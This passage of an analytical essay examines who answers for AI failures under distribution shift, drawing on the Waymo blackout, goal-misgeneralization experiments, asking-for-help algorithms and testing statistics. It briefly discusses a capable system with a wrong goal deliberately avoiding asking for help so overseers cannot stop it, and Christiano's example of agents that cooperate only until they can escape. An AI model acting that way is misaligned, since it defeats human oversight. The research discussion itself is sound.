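Now suppose better sensors would prevent the remaining injuries but cost $1,500 per robot and last five seasons. They would prevent an expected loss of only $60 per robot each season, or $300 over the five seasons. The company doesn't have to install them, however large its fleet, because every robot would need its own sensors. If a tested robot then gets confused in a way that only those sensors would have prevented, the company has a good excuse under the Hand formula.

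The first calculation may roughly apply to Waymo. The company says it set up its confirmation requests during its early deployment and is now refining them to match its current scale. A precaution against an overloaded queue may not have been worth much when there were few cars, but it is worth more with hundreds of cars in one city. One of Waymo's remedies, an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, was in place within six weeks. That suggests B was small, though Waymo may have found the remedy so quickly only because it had learned from the blackout what to build.

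The formula requires a value for P, and under distribution shift the developer often has none. Lacking one is a limited defense, because a developer that chose not to test its robot in the rain can't claim that the risk looked small.

### Harm aimed at nobody

The third claim is that confusion isn't directed against anyone. That's usually true, and it matters when we compare the worst harm each kind of failure can cause. But it is a weak excuse, because people can be negligent without meaning to harm anyone.

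Undirected failures can also do more damage in a fleet than among human drivers, because the cars can all fail at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 human drivers independently has a 1 percent chance of freezing at a dark traffic light. About ten will freeze, scattered around the city. If 1,000 cars instead share the same software and remote workers, and there is a 1 percent chance that they all freeze together, the average number of frozen cars is still ten. But when the failure happens, all 1,000 freeze, and an ambulance may find every route blocked. Smith was struck by images from the blackout of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which makes a jam harder to clear. Langosco and colleagues may be right that capability failures risk only accidents, but a thousand accidents at the same time would still be a disaster.

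People can also exploit an AI's confusion once they learn how to cause it. If a thief discovers that a bright lamp makes a delivery robot circle, he can steal a parcel every evening. The robot is no more malicious than before, but its failures now consistently harm the company's customers and benefit the thief. Once the company has heard about the lamp, it can't excuse the next theft as bad luck.

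### Answering for the decision to deploy

Even when nobody could have prevented the robot's confusion on the day, somebody decided to put it on that street. Keeping a system out of conditions it can't handle is also a precaution, and it means giving up the work the system would have done.

Suppose a courier firm has robots that never went through the wet-weather tests. A season has fifty wet days, and on each one a robot has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring someone. If the average loss is $600,000, the expected loss is $6 a day. If keeping a robot indoors costs $10 a day in missed deliveries, the firm may send it out. On a street beside an emergency hospital, however, a robot that is just as confused could also delay ambulances by circling. If that raises the average loss to $2 million, the expected loss is $20 a day and the firm should keep the robot indoors.

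High stakes can therefore make a failure inexcusable even when confusion is rare and undirected. Christiano's argument is consistent with this, since it exempts benign failures only where the situation isn't already dangerous. Whether the developer or the courier firm is responsible depends on which of them knew the robot's limits.

California's regulators treated the blackout largely as a question of whether to permit deployment. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that a company can handle an earthquake. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a January conference before the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets.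 Waymo disclosed the figures three weeks later.

When Waymo applied to expand its service, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked for more information. In May the company detailed how it would protect riders during disruptions (California Public Utilities Commission, letter, 2026). In August the commission approved the expansion, which covers 18 counties (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, 2026). By then Waymo cars had contributed to another traffic jam, on the Fourth of July. Afterward, the mayor asked the state for standards for emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

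The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. They require companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials issue electronic orders to clear an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The department first published a draft in April 2025, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, so the rules were not simply a response to the blackout. If anything, that date weakens the claim that nobody was thinking about such problems.

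A later order makes permission to drive on freeways depend directly on demonstrated competence. In May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways to look into safety concerns around construction sites. After they returned, three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101. The California DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways until Waymo shows that they can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions.

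The construction zone failure would be harder for the company to excuse than the blackout failure, because it had already identified that weakness and can't very well say the problem had never occurred to it. How much harder depends on what it tested between May and its return, since even careful testing can miss something.

### Judging the machine by a human standard

Some scholars want to apply the standard of reasonableness to the system's behavior as well as to the people behind it. Rane proposes that researchers test models against what a reasonable person would do in the same situation. She argues that the type of error matters as well as the number, and suggests asking whether a human could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage.

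The stalled robotaxis do badly on this test. A human driver who hesitates at a dark signal will usually move if a firefighter waves her on. When a driverless car blocks an emergency crew, San Francisco's firefighters may try hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's speaker system, then move the car themselves. Each stop may have been cautious, but a reasonable person wouldn't sit in a junction for several minutes waiting for permission.

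Legal scholars have proposed similar standards for deciding who pays. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn points out that the law would judge the same wrong diagnosis by different rules depending on whether it came from a doctor or a program. She proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard to reduce the difference. Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a defect however careful it was. Ryan Abbott argues that once a supplier has shown its system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should instead ask whether the system acted negligently. He hopes this would encourage companies to replace people with safer machines.

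A program can't pay damages, so if it is found to have acted unreasonably, someone else has to be liable. Mihailis Diamantis has suggested treating a company as the employer of the algorithms it controls and benefits from. The company would then be liable for their wrongs much as it is for those of its staff.

One objection to all these standards is that machines often make errors no person would make. Suppose one self-driving system causes ten injuries per million trips, all through mistakes human drivers also make, while another causes only one, by circling in a junction. If we ask only whether a reasonable person might have made the same mistake, the second system looks worse, though most pedestrians would surely prefer it.

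Rane would presumably reply that strange errors cause problems of their own. Other road users expect human mistakes and can often compensate for them, but they don't know how to respond to a robot going round in circles. This is a good reason to count strange errors more heavily, but not to ignore how rare they are. The test is also a poor measure of the developer's care, because even a careful company may release a system that makes one bizarre mistake, and a careless one may avoid such mistakes by luck.

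A human standard can also be too lenient. A court might forgive a driver for failing to see a cyclist in dark clothes on an unlit road. A car that measures distance with lasers doesn't need daylight to detect a cyclist, so if it hits one, its developer can't rely on the driver's excuse.

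## Systems that stop or ask for help in unfamiliar conditions

A robot can avoid doing harm in the rain without knowing how to work in it. On Monday, the delivery robot could have pulled in to the kerb when its camera image stopped resembling anything from the summer. On Tuesday, it could have kept the medicine on board and sent the company a picture of the wet step. Stopping or asking for help might therefore have prevented both accidents, even if the company hadn't specifically foreseen glare or open steps. But the robot would have had to recognize that something was unfamiliar, and it isn't obvious that a system with a wrong goal gives any sign of unfamiliarity.

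### Asking a mentor in the coin game

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested the precaution on an agent with a wrong goal, apparently for the first time. They used the video game in which an agent runs past its coin because in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and hitting a monster or running out of time earns nothing.

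The mentor was a second agent that the researchers had trained on levels with the coin in random places. It stood in for a human supervisor who knows what to do in the new conditions. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the next action for it, and then the first agent took over again. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 different levels.

Trinh and colleagues recorded the share of time steps on which the agent asked for help. They set no penalty for asking because, although it takes up a supervisor's time, how much that matters varies from one use to another. One rule for asking is better than another if the agent earns more points with it for the same amount of help.

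At each step, the agent gives every available action a probability and then draws an action according to those probabilities. Five of the rules treat the probabilities as a sign of how sure the agent is. Under the simplest, the agent asks for help when its highest probability is low, so it would ask at 0.4 but perhaps not at 0.9. Another rule uses the probability of the action the agent drew, and two more use the raw scores behind the probabilities. The last uses entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly across actions. The researchers set the thresholds from training. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks whenever its highest probability is lower than it was on 80 percent of training steps.

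Two other rules instead use Deep-SVDD to detect unusual observations. This method turns each training observation into a point, fits the smallest sphere it can around those points, and scores a new observation by its distance from the center. The input was the game image for one rule and the agent's internal encoding of that image for the other.

Every rule for when to ask for help did better than never asking. The five probability rules did about equally well, and Deep-SVDD did clearly better than them when it used the internal encoding but only barely better when it used the raw image. An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did significantly better than the probability rules and about as well as the better version of Deep-SVDD. The help was useful, but trying to detect when the agent needed it added little or nothing.

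The timing of the requests probably explains this. Under the probability rules, the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was what had changed. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough for the mentor to steer the agent to the coin.

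A late request for help is still useful if someone can undo the error. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid situations a robot can't get out of alone, and asks for help if the robot ends up in one anyway. Their example is a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table. A person can put the object back, but a late request wouldn't save a box of medicine that has stood in the rain for an hour.

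### Does a wrong goal show up as uncertainty?

Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems directly on the new levels to find out how much better the requests for help could have been. At every step, each system only had to choose between the agent's action and the mentor's. Developers normally can't train a system this way because they don't have access to the new conditions in advance, but the results give them a target. Both systems far outperformed all the other rules, and even the mentor playing alone.

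The first system received the game image and asked for help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal encoding, and asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were and the mentor's jumps were useful. The researchers suspect that the agent's encoding doesn't represent the coin at all, which fits Langosco's earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates of future reward. If they are right, no rule that relied on the agent's internal state could have detected that the coin had moved.

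The threshold results also suggest that the agent was, on average, about as sure of its actions in the new levels as in training, although it kept missing the coin. Trinh and colleagues report that setting the threshold at a given percentile of the training values led to almost exactly that percentage of requests, so the 20th percentile produced requests on about 20 percent of steps. An agent that was less sure of itself in the new levels would have asked more often.

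We would expect this from an underspecified goal. If the delivery robot has learned to put parcels on front steps, rain doesn't change where the parcel goes, so the robot will probably choose the step as confidently in October as in July. Its probabilities can show that it is unsure how to reach that goal, but not that the goal is wrong.

Ordinary errors are more likely to come with a detectable sign, such as low confidence. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Benjamin Plaut, who worked on the mentor experiment, reports a test of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether that answer was correct, especially in more capable models. Chat models' probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning that answers given 90 percent probability were not right 90 percent of the time, but they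 still tended to be higher for right answers. The robot's probabilities might similarly have dropped in Monday's glare, though networks are sometimes confidently wrong about strange images.

The agenda also describes a newer version of the coin experiment, in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked for help. Two simple rules did best: asking when the highest probability is low, and asking with the same small probability at every step. The second rule gives most of the help to levels where the agent has been running for a long time without finding the coin. If the probability is 1 percent, for example, the agent will have asked at least once in about 39 percent of levels that last 50 steps and 87 percent of those that last 200. More elaborate detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

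Plaut calls the results moderate at best. He also points out that waiting to see whether the agent gets stuck works only because reaching the wall without the coin does no harm in this game. Such a rule would not help the delivery robot, because leaving a parcel on the wrong spot takes no longer than leaving it on the right one.

### Regret and errors that cannot be undone

Learning theorists usually measure the cost of learning by regret, which is the difference between what a learner earned and what some better policy would have earned:

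Regret(T) = Σ (reward of the better policy at step t − reward of the learner at step t)

Regret is summed over T steps, and a standard guarantee is that it grows more slowly than T, so average regret per step falls toward zero. For example, a guarantee that allows √T ruined parcels in T deliveries allows 100 in the first 10,000 deliveries and 1,000 in the first million. The error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but the total rises tenfold. A company can refund 1,000 parcels, but the same guarantee would be useless if each error killed someone.

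Most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every kind of behavior and keep what works, which is sensible only if the learner can make up for any bad trial later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways the theory builds in the assumption that the learner can recover. Some models regularly reset the learner to a starting point, and others assume it can get from any situation to any other. A less obvious way is to measure regret, the learner's shortfall against a better policy, only from the learner's present position. By that measure, a delivery robot that has driven into a canal has no further regret, since no policy could do better from there.

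Without an assumption like this, a learner on its own can't succeed. Suppose that one of two buttons leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell them apart. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner can find out which button is which only by pressing one, and it can't undo that choice.

Paul Christiano writes in *Handling adversarial errors*, an essay on Arbital, that we can often prove a learner won't make too many mistakes in total, but it's hard to say much about when it will make them. A situation that was missing from training does no damage until it comes up, and it may come up at the worst possible moment.

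Christiano also warned that "one" mistake can cover many bad decisions. If people check a random 1 percent of a system's decisions and it learns only from those checks, it will make about 99 bad decisions, on average, before the one that somebody corrects. A guarantee of at most ten mistakes then allows about 1,000 bad decisions. A system that stops learning when it is released, like the delivery robot, may repeat the same error indefinitely.

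Random checks may also miss the one judgment that matters. In Christiano's example, an AI says whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check its answer, we ask the same question about each half of the range, see whether the answers are consistent, pick one half at random and repeat until a single number is left. If the AI's only error is to treat 1 as prime, its answer for the full range is wrong, but only the one check in 8,000 that ends at the number 1 reveals the error. Christiano concluded that developers should aim for systems that can survive a few errors at the worst possible times.

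The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists similar open problems. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that continuing to train a system during use can reduce distribution shift but limits only average regret, so "single errors could still occur". Some methods of supervision aim to guarantee a property such as honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 0.1 percent, the guarantee fails in about 1,000 of every million actions. The institute asks whether overseers could apply training of this kind to candidate actions before the system takes any of them, and whether they could restrict what the system can do in the remaining cases.

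### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the average with the probability of getting through the whole period safely. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a single car crash. At each step t, the payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product

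μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

Small risks compound quickly. If each delivery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreparable harm, the probability of making 10,000 deliveries without causing any is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus the agent's, and the aim is for this difference to shrink toward zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The agent should also need the mentor on a shrinking share of steps.

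When the agent asks, the mentor shows what they would do in the present situation. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. To learn from the mentor's answers, it needs what the researchers call local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here π(x) and π(x′) are the mentor's actions in the present situation x and an earlier situation x′, and L is a constant. The formula means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation can add only a little risk.

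Suppose wetness runs from 0 to 1 and L is 0.02. The mentor showed the robot how to cross a junction at a wetness of 0.30. If it's 0.35 today, copying that crossing adds at most 0.02 × 0.05 to the risk, or 1 in 1,000. If it's 0.90, the extra risk could be as much as 12 in 1,000. A robot that asks for help whenever the distance is more than 0.1 would copy the crossing in the first case and call the mentor in the second.

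The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which keeps the number of errors low, and asks the mentor when the situation is unfamiliar, which limits the harm from each error. It also asks at random now and then, because it gets feedback only from the mentor. A situation is unfamiliar if it is unlike any earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent now proposes. A robot proposing to use an open step in the rain would have to ask unless the mentor had already used one in similar rain.

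Even so, the researchers first prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many separate regions that the agent never asks a question in most of them, and an answer in one region gives no information about the others. Their positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn.

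How often the agent has to ask depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof limits the additional risk to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a question to T^(−1/(4n+2)). The second expression gives:

| Decisions | Share with a question, 1 feature | Share with a question, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 85% |
| 1 million | 10% | 72% |
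| 1 billion | 3% | 61% |

These figures are worst-case limits, and an actual agent might ask fewer questions. But with ten features the limit doesn't fall to 10 percent until the agent has made 10^42 decisions, and a camera image has far more than ten features. Plaut says the algorithm isn't meant for practical use. It does show that an agent can, in principle, become independent without first causing the disasters it needs to avoid.

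The 2025 paper extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next, with no resets. Such an agent can stay safe and also obtain nearly as much reward as the mentor over time, while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. Regret here is the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have obtained from the same start, so the robot in the canal is no longer judged only on how well it acts once it is there.

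### Too many questions, or nobody to answer them

A detector can easily produce more requests for help than people can answer. Suppose 1 percent of deliveries involve unfamiliar conditions, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but gives a false alarm on 5 percent of ordinary deliveries. In 10,000 deliveries it will make 585 requests, only 90 of which involve unfamiliar conditions, and it will miss 10 unfamiliar cases. Supervisors who find that about six in seven requests are false alarms may start approving them without looking.

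Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents. In the San Francisco blackout, too many Waymo cars asked for help at once. Plaut thinks developers should not deploy systems in high-stakes settings unless people can at least partly supervise them, but he expects commercial pressure to deploy them anyway.

The mentor may also be wrong. The guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor can meet them and still do a lot of harm. In the coin experiment, the mentor had trained in the conditions that were new to the agent, an advantage that a remote worker who has never seen the street doesn't have.

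If nobody is available to help, the system can decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that either follows its trained policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with the distance from familiar conditions. They prove that an agent that always acts the first time, however strange the situation, can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar conditions and stops acting in any part of it that proves harmful.

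Caution has a drawback here too, because an agent that abstains doesn't find out what would have happened. Liaw and Plaut show that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret will fall toward zero. The agent can safely do nothing, but it may miss a great deal of useful work without ever finding out. UK AISI raises the same problem about training. When a model declines hard cases, its overseers learn nothing from the cases they most need to understand. The institute would like methods that let a system decline while still guaranteeing that its overseers learn as much as possible.

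These results also assume that doing nothing is safe. It often is for a robot beside a garden gate, but it wasn't for Waymo's cars in the blackout. A developer who relies on stopping therefore has to decide in advance where the system can stop safely.

Language models that use software tools can decline some tasks with little loss of overall helpfulness. Plaut describes an experiment in which 12 models attempted 144 simulated tasks, and another model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. When the models were told to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the option to quit caused these changes, because the researchers had not yet compared it with a plain instruction to be careful.

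The hardest problem is a change that the detector misses. The theory assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that similar situations carry similar risks. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped between those sizes, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as alike. Similarly, a damp step may look almost the same as a dry one to the delivery robot's camera, even though the difference determines whether the medicine survives.

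A sufficiently capable system with a wrong goal might also deliberately avoid asking for help, because a supervisor would stop it. Plaut thinks this is likely. He wants developers to use his approach in training, so that the system remains uncertain about its objective and has a reason to ask. He does not offer it as a way to catch a released system that avoids asking.

### When failing to ask removes the excuse

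Stopping or asking for help is useful whatever the new condition is, so a developer can owe this precaution without having foreseen the condition. "Nobody could have foreseen this" is usually no excuse if a reliable sign of unfamiliar conditions was available and the system could have stopped safely or reached someone who knew what to do. The precaution must also pass the Hand formula, which requires its burden to be less than the expected harm it would prevent.

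Monday's accident probably meets this description. The camera image was unlike anything in the summer's record, and there was a kerb nearby. If even a basic detector would have picked up the difference, the company can't excuse the circling by saying wet asphalt was new to the robot, because that was the reason to stop.

A detector that used the robot's own uncertainty might well not have triggered on Tuesday. But the company knew it had trained the robot only in dry weather, so it could have taken the simpler step of adding a rain sensor and a fixed rule that the robot must call for instructions when the sensor is wet. The rule doesn't depend on what the robot has learned, so it would work even if the robot's goal was wrong. The company's failure to include it seems hard to excuse in either accident.

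The coin game is a better model for changes that are harder to specify in advance. Its developers could hardly have written a rule for every object that might move, and the detectors that Trinh and colleagues tried did no better than asking for help at random. If a company installed the best available detector and its robot then failed without warning, the company could fairly say that the robot's failure to ask for help was excusable, but it would still have to explain why it trusted the robot to pursue the right goal.

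Responsibility can also shift after a system asks for help. If the robot stops at the kerb and calls the courier firm, but nobody is on duty or an operator who hasn't looked at the picture tells it to carry on, the developer has done its part and the firm is responsible for what happens next.

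## Could testing have revealed the wrong goal?

In September, the company could have hosed down the front step of a test house, sent the robot up the path with a box, and opened the box an hour later. Tuesday's accident looks hard to excuse largely because this would have been so easy. The argument for blaming the developer makes four claims:

1. The wrong goal was already present when the developer released the system.
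2. There was a separating test, meaning a situation in which the intended goal and the learned goal call for different actions.
3. The developer could have found and run that test at a reasonable cost.
4. Somebody would have recognized what the result meant.

If one of these claims is false, the developer may have an excuse. The claims also give us no reason to judge the two failures differently if all of them are just as true of confusion.

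### Was the wrong goal there at release?

The company stopped training the robot at the end of the summer, so its parameters were the same when it ruined the medicine as when it left the factory. Its tendency to use open steps in the rain was therefore present at release, as was its tendency to circle in glare. If "present at release" only means that the network would have behaved this way in the right conditions, it is true of every failure of a system that has stopped learning.

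Christiano argues that competent misbehavior has to use parts of the network that were already active in training. If he is right, a wrong goal is present in those parts before it causes any misbehavior. A developer might find them by studying the network on ordinary training data, without guessing which conditions would cause trouble.

Christiano imagined human evolution as an alien project to produce a mathematician. The aliens give some humans problems, which the humans always solve faithfully. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape. Christiano called the example exotic but thought the same thing could easily happen in messier, more realistic cases.

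An online discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, turned this argument into a stronger claim: if conditions are so unfamiliar that a system no longer pursues the right goal, it won't act intelligently either. That would make goal misgeneralization nearly impossible. The person who proposed the claim also recognized that a network may have parts that are good at particular tasks, and that conditions may still be familiar to these parts when they are unfamiliar to the system as a whole. Another participant doubted Christiano's own argument, because the regularities that a system's good behavior depends on may stop holding before those that its skills depend on.

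One respondent, apparently Christiano himself, rejected the stronger claim. The respondent argued that the machinery does the same thing in use as in training, but that this needn't serve the same goal in new conditions, or any goal related to the training score. The respondent claimed only that the machinery is active in training, where engineers have some hope of finding it.

Finding the mechanism behind a behavior may not be enough to reveal the wrong goal, though. The delivery robot's network presumably contained something that recognized a front step and started the unloading. An engineer who found it in July would have had no reason to worry, because a robot with the right goal would also need something like it in dry weather.

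The coin game offers a little evidence that inspecting an agent's internals can help. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most affected the critic's estimate of future reward. Even on training levels, the wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin. A developer who saw such a map before release would have had a reason to move the coin and test the agent again. But they would probably have guessed that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, when its behavior fits "keep moving right" better. The researchers add that the maps don't rule out some influence from the coin.

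### A fault that develops in use

Systems that keep learning after release may not have the wrong goal at the start. In Tree Gridworld, an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. New trees grow faster when more are standing, and hardly grow when none are left. The agent learns as it goes, and nobody resets its surroundings.

At first the tree-chopping agent acts at random, rarely chops anything, and usually has about ten trees around it. At this stage, getting better at chopping would serve either goal, chopping sustainably or chopping as fast as possible. As it improves, the agent clears all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the environment and earns almost no reward for a long time before it learns to spare the last few. Eventually it chops readily only when at least seven trees are standing. In a variant where trees cannot grow back once all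 are gone, the agent still drives them extinct and can never recover.

As the agent became competent, it caused a shortage of trees, which was a distribution shift. Anyone who inspected the agent on its first day would have found random behavior and no goal. Its developers had released a learning process that led to the wrong goal. They could still have discovered this by letting a copy run ahead in simulation, so the developer of such a system isn't automatically excused. But the test has to cover what the system will become, and its reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is.

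### Tests that would have been cheap

When a wrong goal has caused an accident, we know that in at least one situation it leads to different behavior than the intended goal would. It is less certain whether the developer could have tested that situation beforehand.

Testers could have discovered the wrong goal in the coin game by moving the coin and watching a few levels. The problem was also easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents and varied the share of training levels in which the coin was in a random place. Randomizing it in just 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 they normally used, greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin in tests. Larger shares helped more. Each training run took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that an agent trained with coins spread over only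 the last fifth of each level could handle coins anywhere.

But a little variety isn't always enough. In another of Langosco's experiments, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed somewhere in a region around the corner, and made that region larger and larger. The agents got better at finding the cheese, but to the researchers' surprise, they still relied on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large.

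Shah and colleagues revealed the wrong goal with an even simpler test. They took an agent trained on 25-step episodes and let it run for 200 steps, and it went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which sometimes found itself without monsters during training, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. A developer could easily think to test a product for as long as customers will use it.

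The short-episode agent's training also included some evidence against its goal. The agent ate some apples and earned points for them, but it never earned points for picking up a shield. This evidence didn't correct the goal because pursuing shields worked well enough while monsters were around. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent learned the right goal just because the training data contained the information needed to learn it.

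### Knowing what to vary

The researchers in these experiments already suspected a particular wrong goal, so they knew what to change. The delivery company didn't know which wrong goal to look for, and its trial deliveries shared thousands of features, any of which the robot might have come to rely on.

Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty with adding variety to training is that developers must anticipate which kinds matter, and they often fail to do so even in image classification. One system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays was more likely to report it when the image came from a hospital with sicker patients. Images from a new hospital can expose that error, but some features stay the same throughout training and are much harder to vary. In an imaginary example from the paper, an AI scheduler learns before the COVID-19 pandemic that Alice meets her friends in restaurants. When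 the pandemic comes, it keeps booking tables even though it can predict that she would prefer a video call. Its developers could have simulated a pandemic, but only if they had thought of that possibility.

Suppose the delivery company lists 30 conditions, each with two values, such as wet or dry, day or night, dog or no dog. It needs 30 trials to change each condition on its own from an ordinary summer delivery, and another 435 to change every pair. But there are 2^30 combinations, more than a billion, and testing them all at one trial a minute would take about 2,000 years.

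This defense is weak for the delivery company, though it is good for some other developers. Rain alone was enough to make the robot behave differently from how it would have with the intended goal, so one of the first 30 trials would have revealed the problem, as long as the test house had an open step. If the robot had used open steps in the rain only at night and when a dog was barking, the company would have had to change three conditions at once to find the fault, and there are 4,060 ways to do that. It would be harsh to blame a small company for missing it.

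A developer can also look for separating tests without first guessing what the wrong goal might be. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many different models that all fit the training data and asking a person for help where they disagree. A developer could use the same disagreements before release to decide where to test. The company might train ten copies of its robot with different random seeds, run them all through simulated streets, and have people check each case where two copies put the parcel in different places.

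Comparing copies trained with different seeds would probably have worked for the agents that had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, since changing only the seed changed which one they preferred. It would have been much less useful in the coin game, where Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong behavior across several seeds, because copies that share an error don't disagree about it.

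### Predicting the goal from the training

Testing would be easier if developers could predict which goals a given kind of training tends to produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do this for small agents that search mazes for colored shapes. For example, an agent might first train to reach a blue diamond, and then a red cross. Some of the mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward. They trained 298 agents this way, then put each into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent did 100 runs for each of 276 pairs of objects, for a total of more than eight million runs.

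Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. This consistency doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the agents' preferences from their training.

For that, Brown and Young built a separate model. It gives every color and shape a value, adds up the two values for each object to get a total V, and predicts

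P(agent reaches A first) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object. The model simulates how training changes the values. Training on a red cross raises the value of red and of crosses, but not equally, because these networks learn shapes more readily than colors. We can put the researchers' fitted numbers into the model for an agent that trained only on red crosses and now has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. By this calculation, it should reach the blue cross first in about 58 percent of runs, the red ring in about 9 percent, and neither in the rest.

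The model predicted the agents' choices better than random guessing and better than the simpler models the researchers compared it with, even when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two. Brown and Young say the predictions weren't perfect. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did nearly as well, although order clearly mattered in some cases. The researchers also trained each agent with a single random seed and used one kind of network in one kind of maze.

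This is encouraging for developers, but its use is limited. The model needed results from many similar agents, and the researchers already knew which features might matter because they had chosen the colors and shapes. A company with a new robot has neither advantage. Still, if it knows that its networks tend to rely on shape, it can test for that before less likely errors.

The study also found that what an agent learned to value in the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when the second stage's goal didn't include it. A company that buys a trained system and trains it further may therefore release a system with a wrong goal that the company didn't create and couldn't detect from its own training data.

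### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the company tests its robot n times and nothing goes wrong. If the robot fails in a proportion p of such deliveries, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, we set this probability to 5 percent and solve for p. For large n this gives

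p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after 3,000 clean trials, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that its robot fails in no more than about one delivery in 1,000.

That limit applies only to deliveries like those in the trials. If 2,970 of them took place in dry weather and 30 in the rain, three of those 30 at night, the company has learned much less about some conditions than about others:

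| Conditions | Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2,970 | 0.1% |
| Wet | 30 | 10% |
| Wet and at night | 3 | 63% |
| Snow | 0 | No limit |

The delivery company had only dry trials, so a few wet ones would have been worth more than thousands of extra dry ones.

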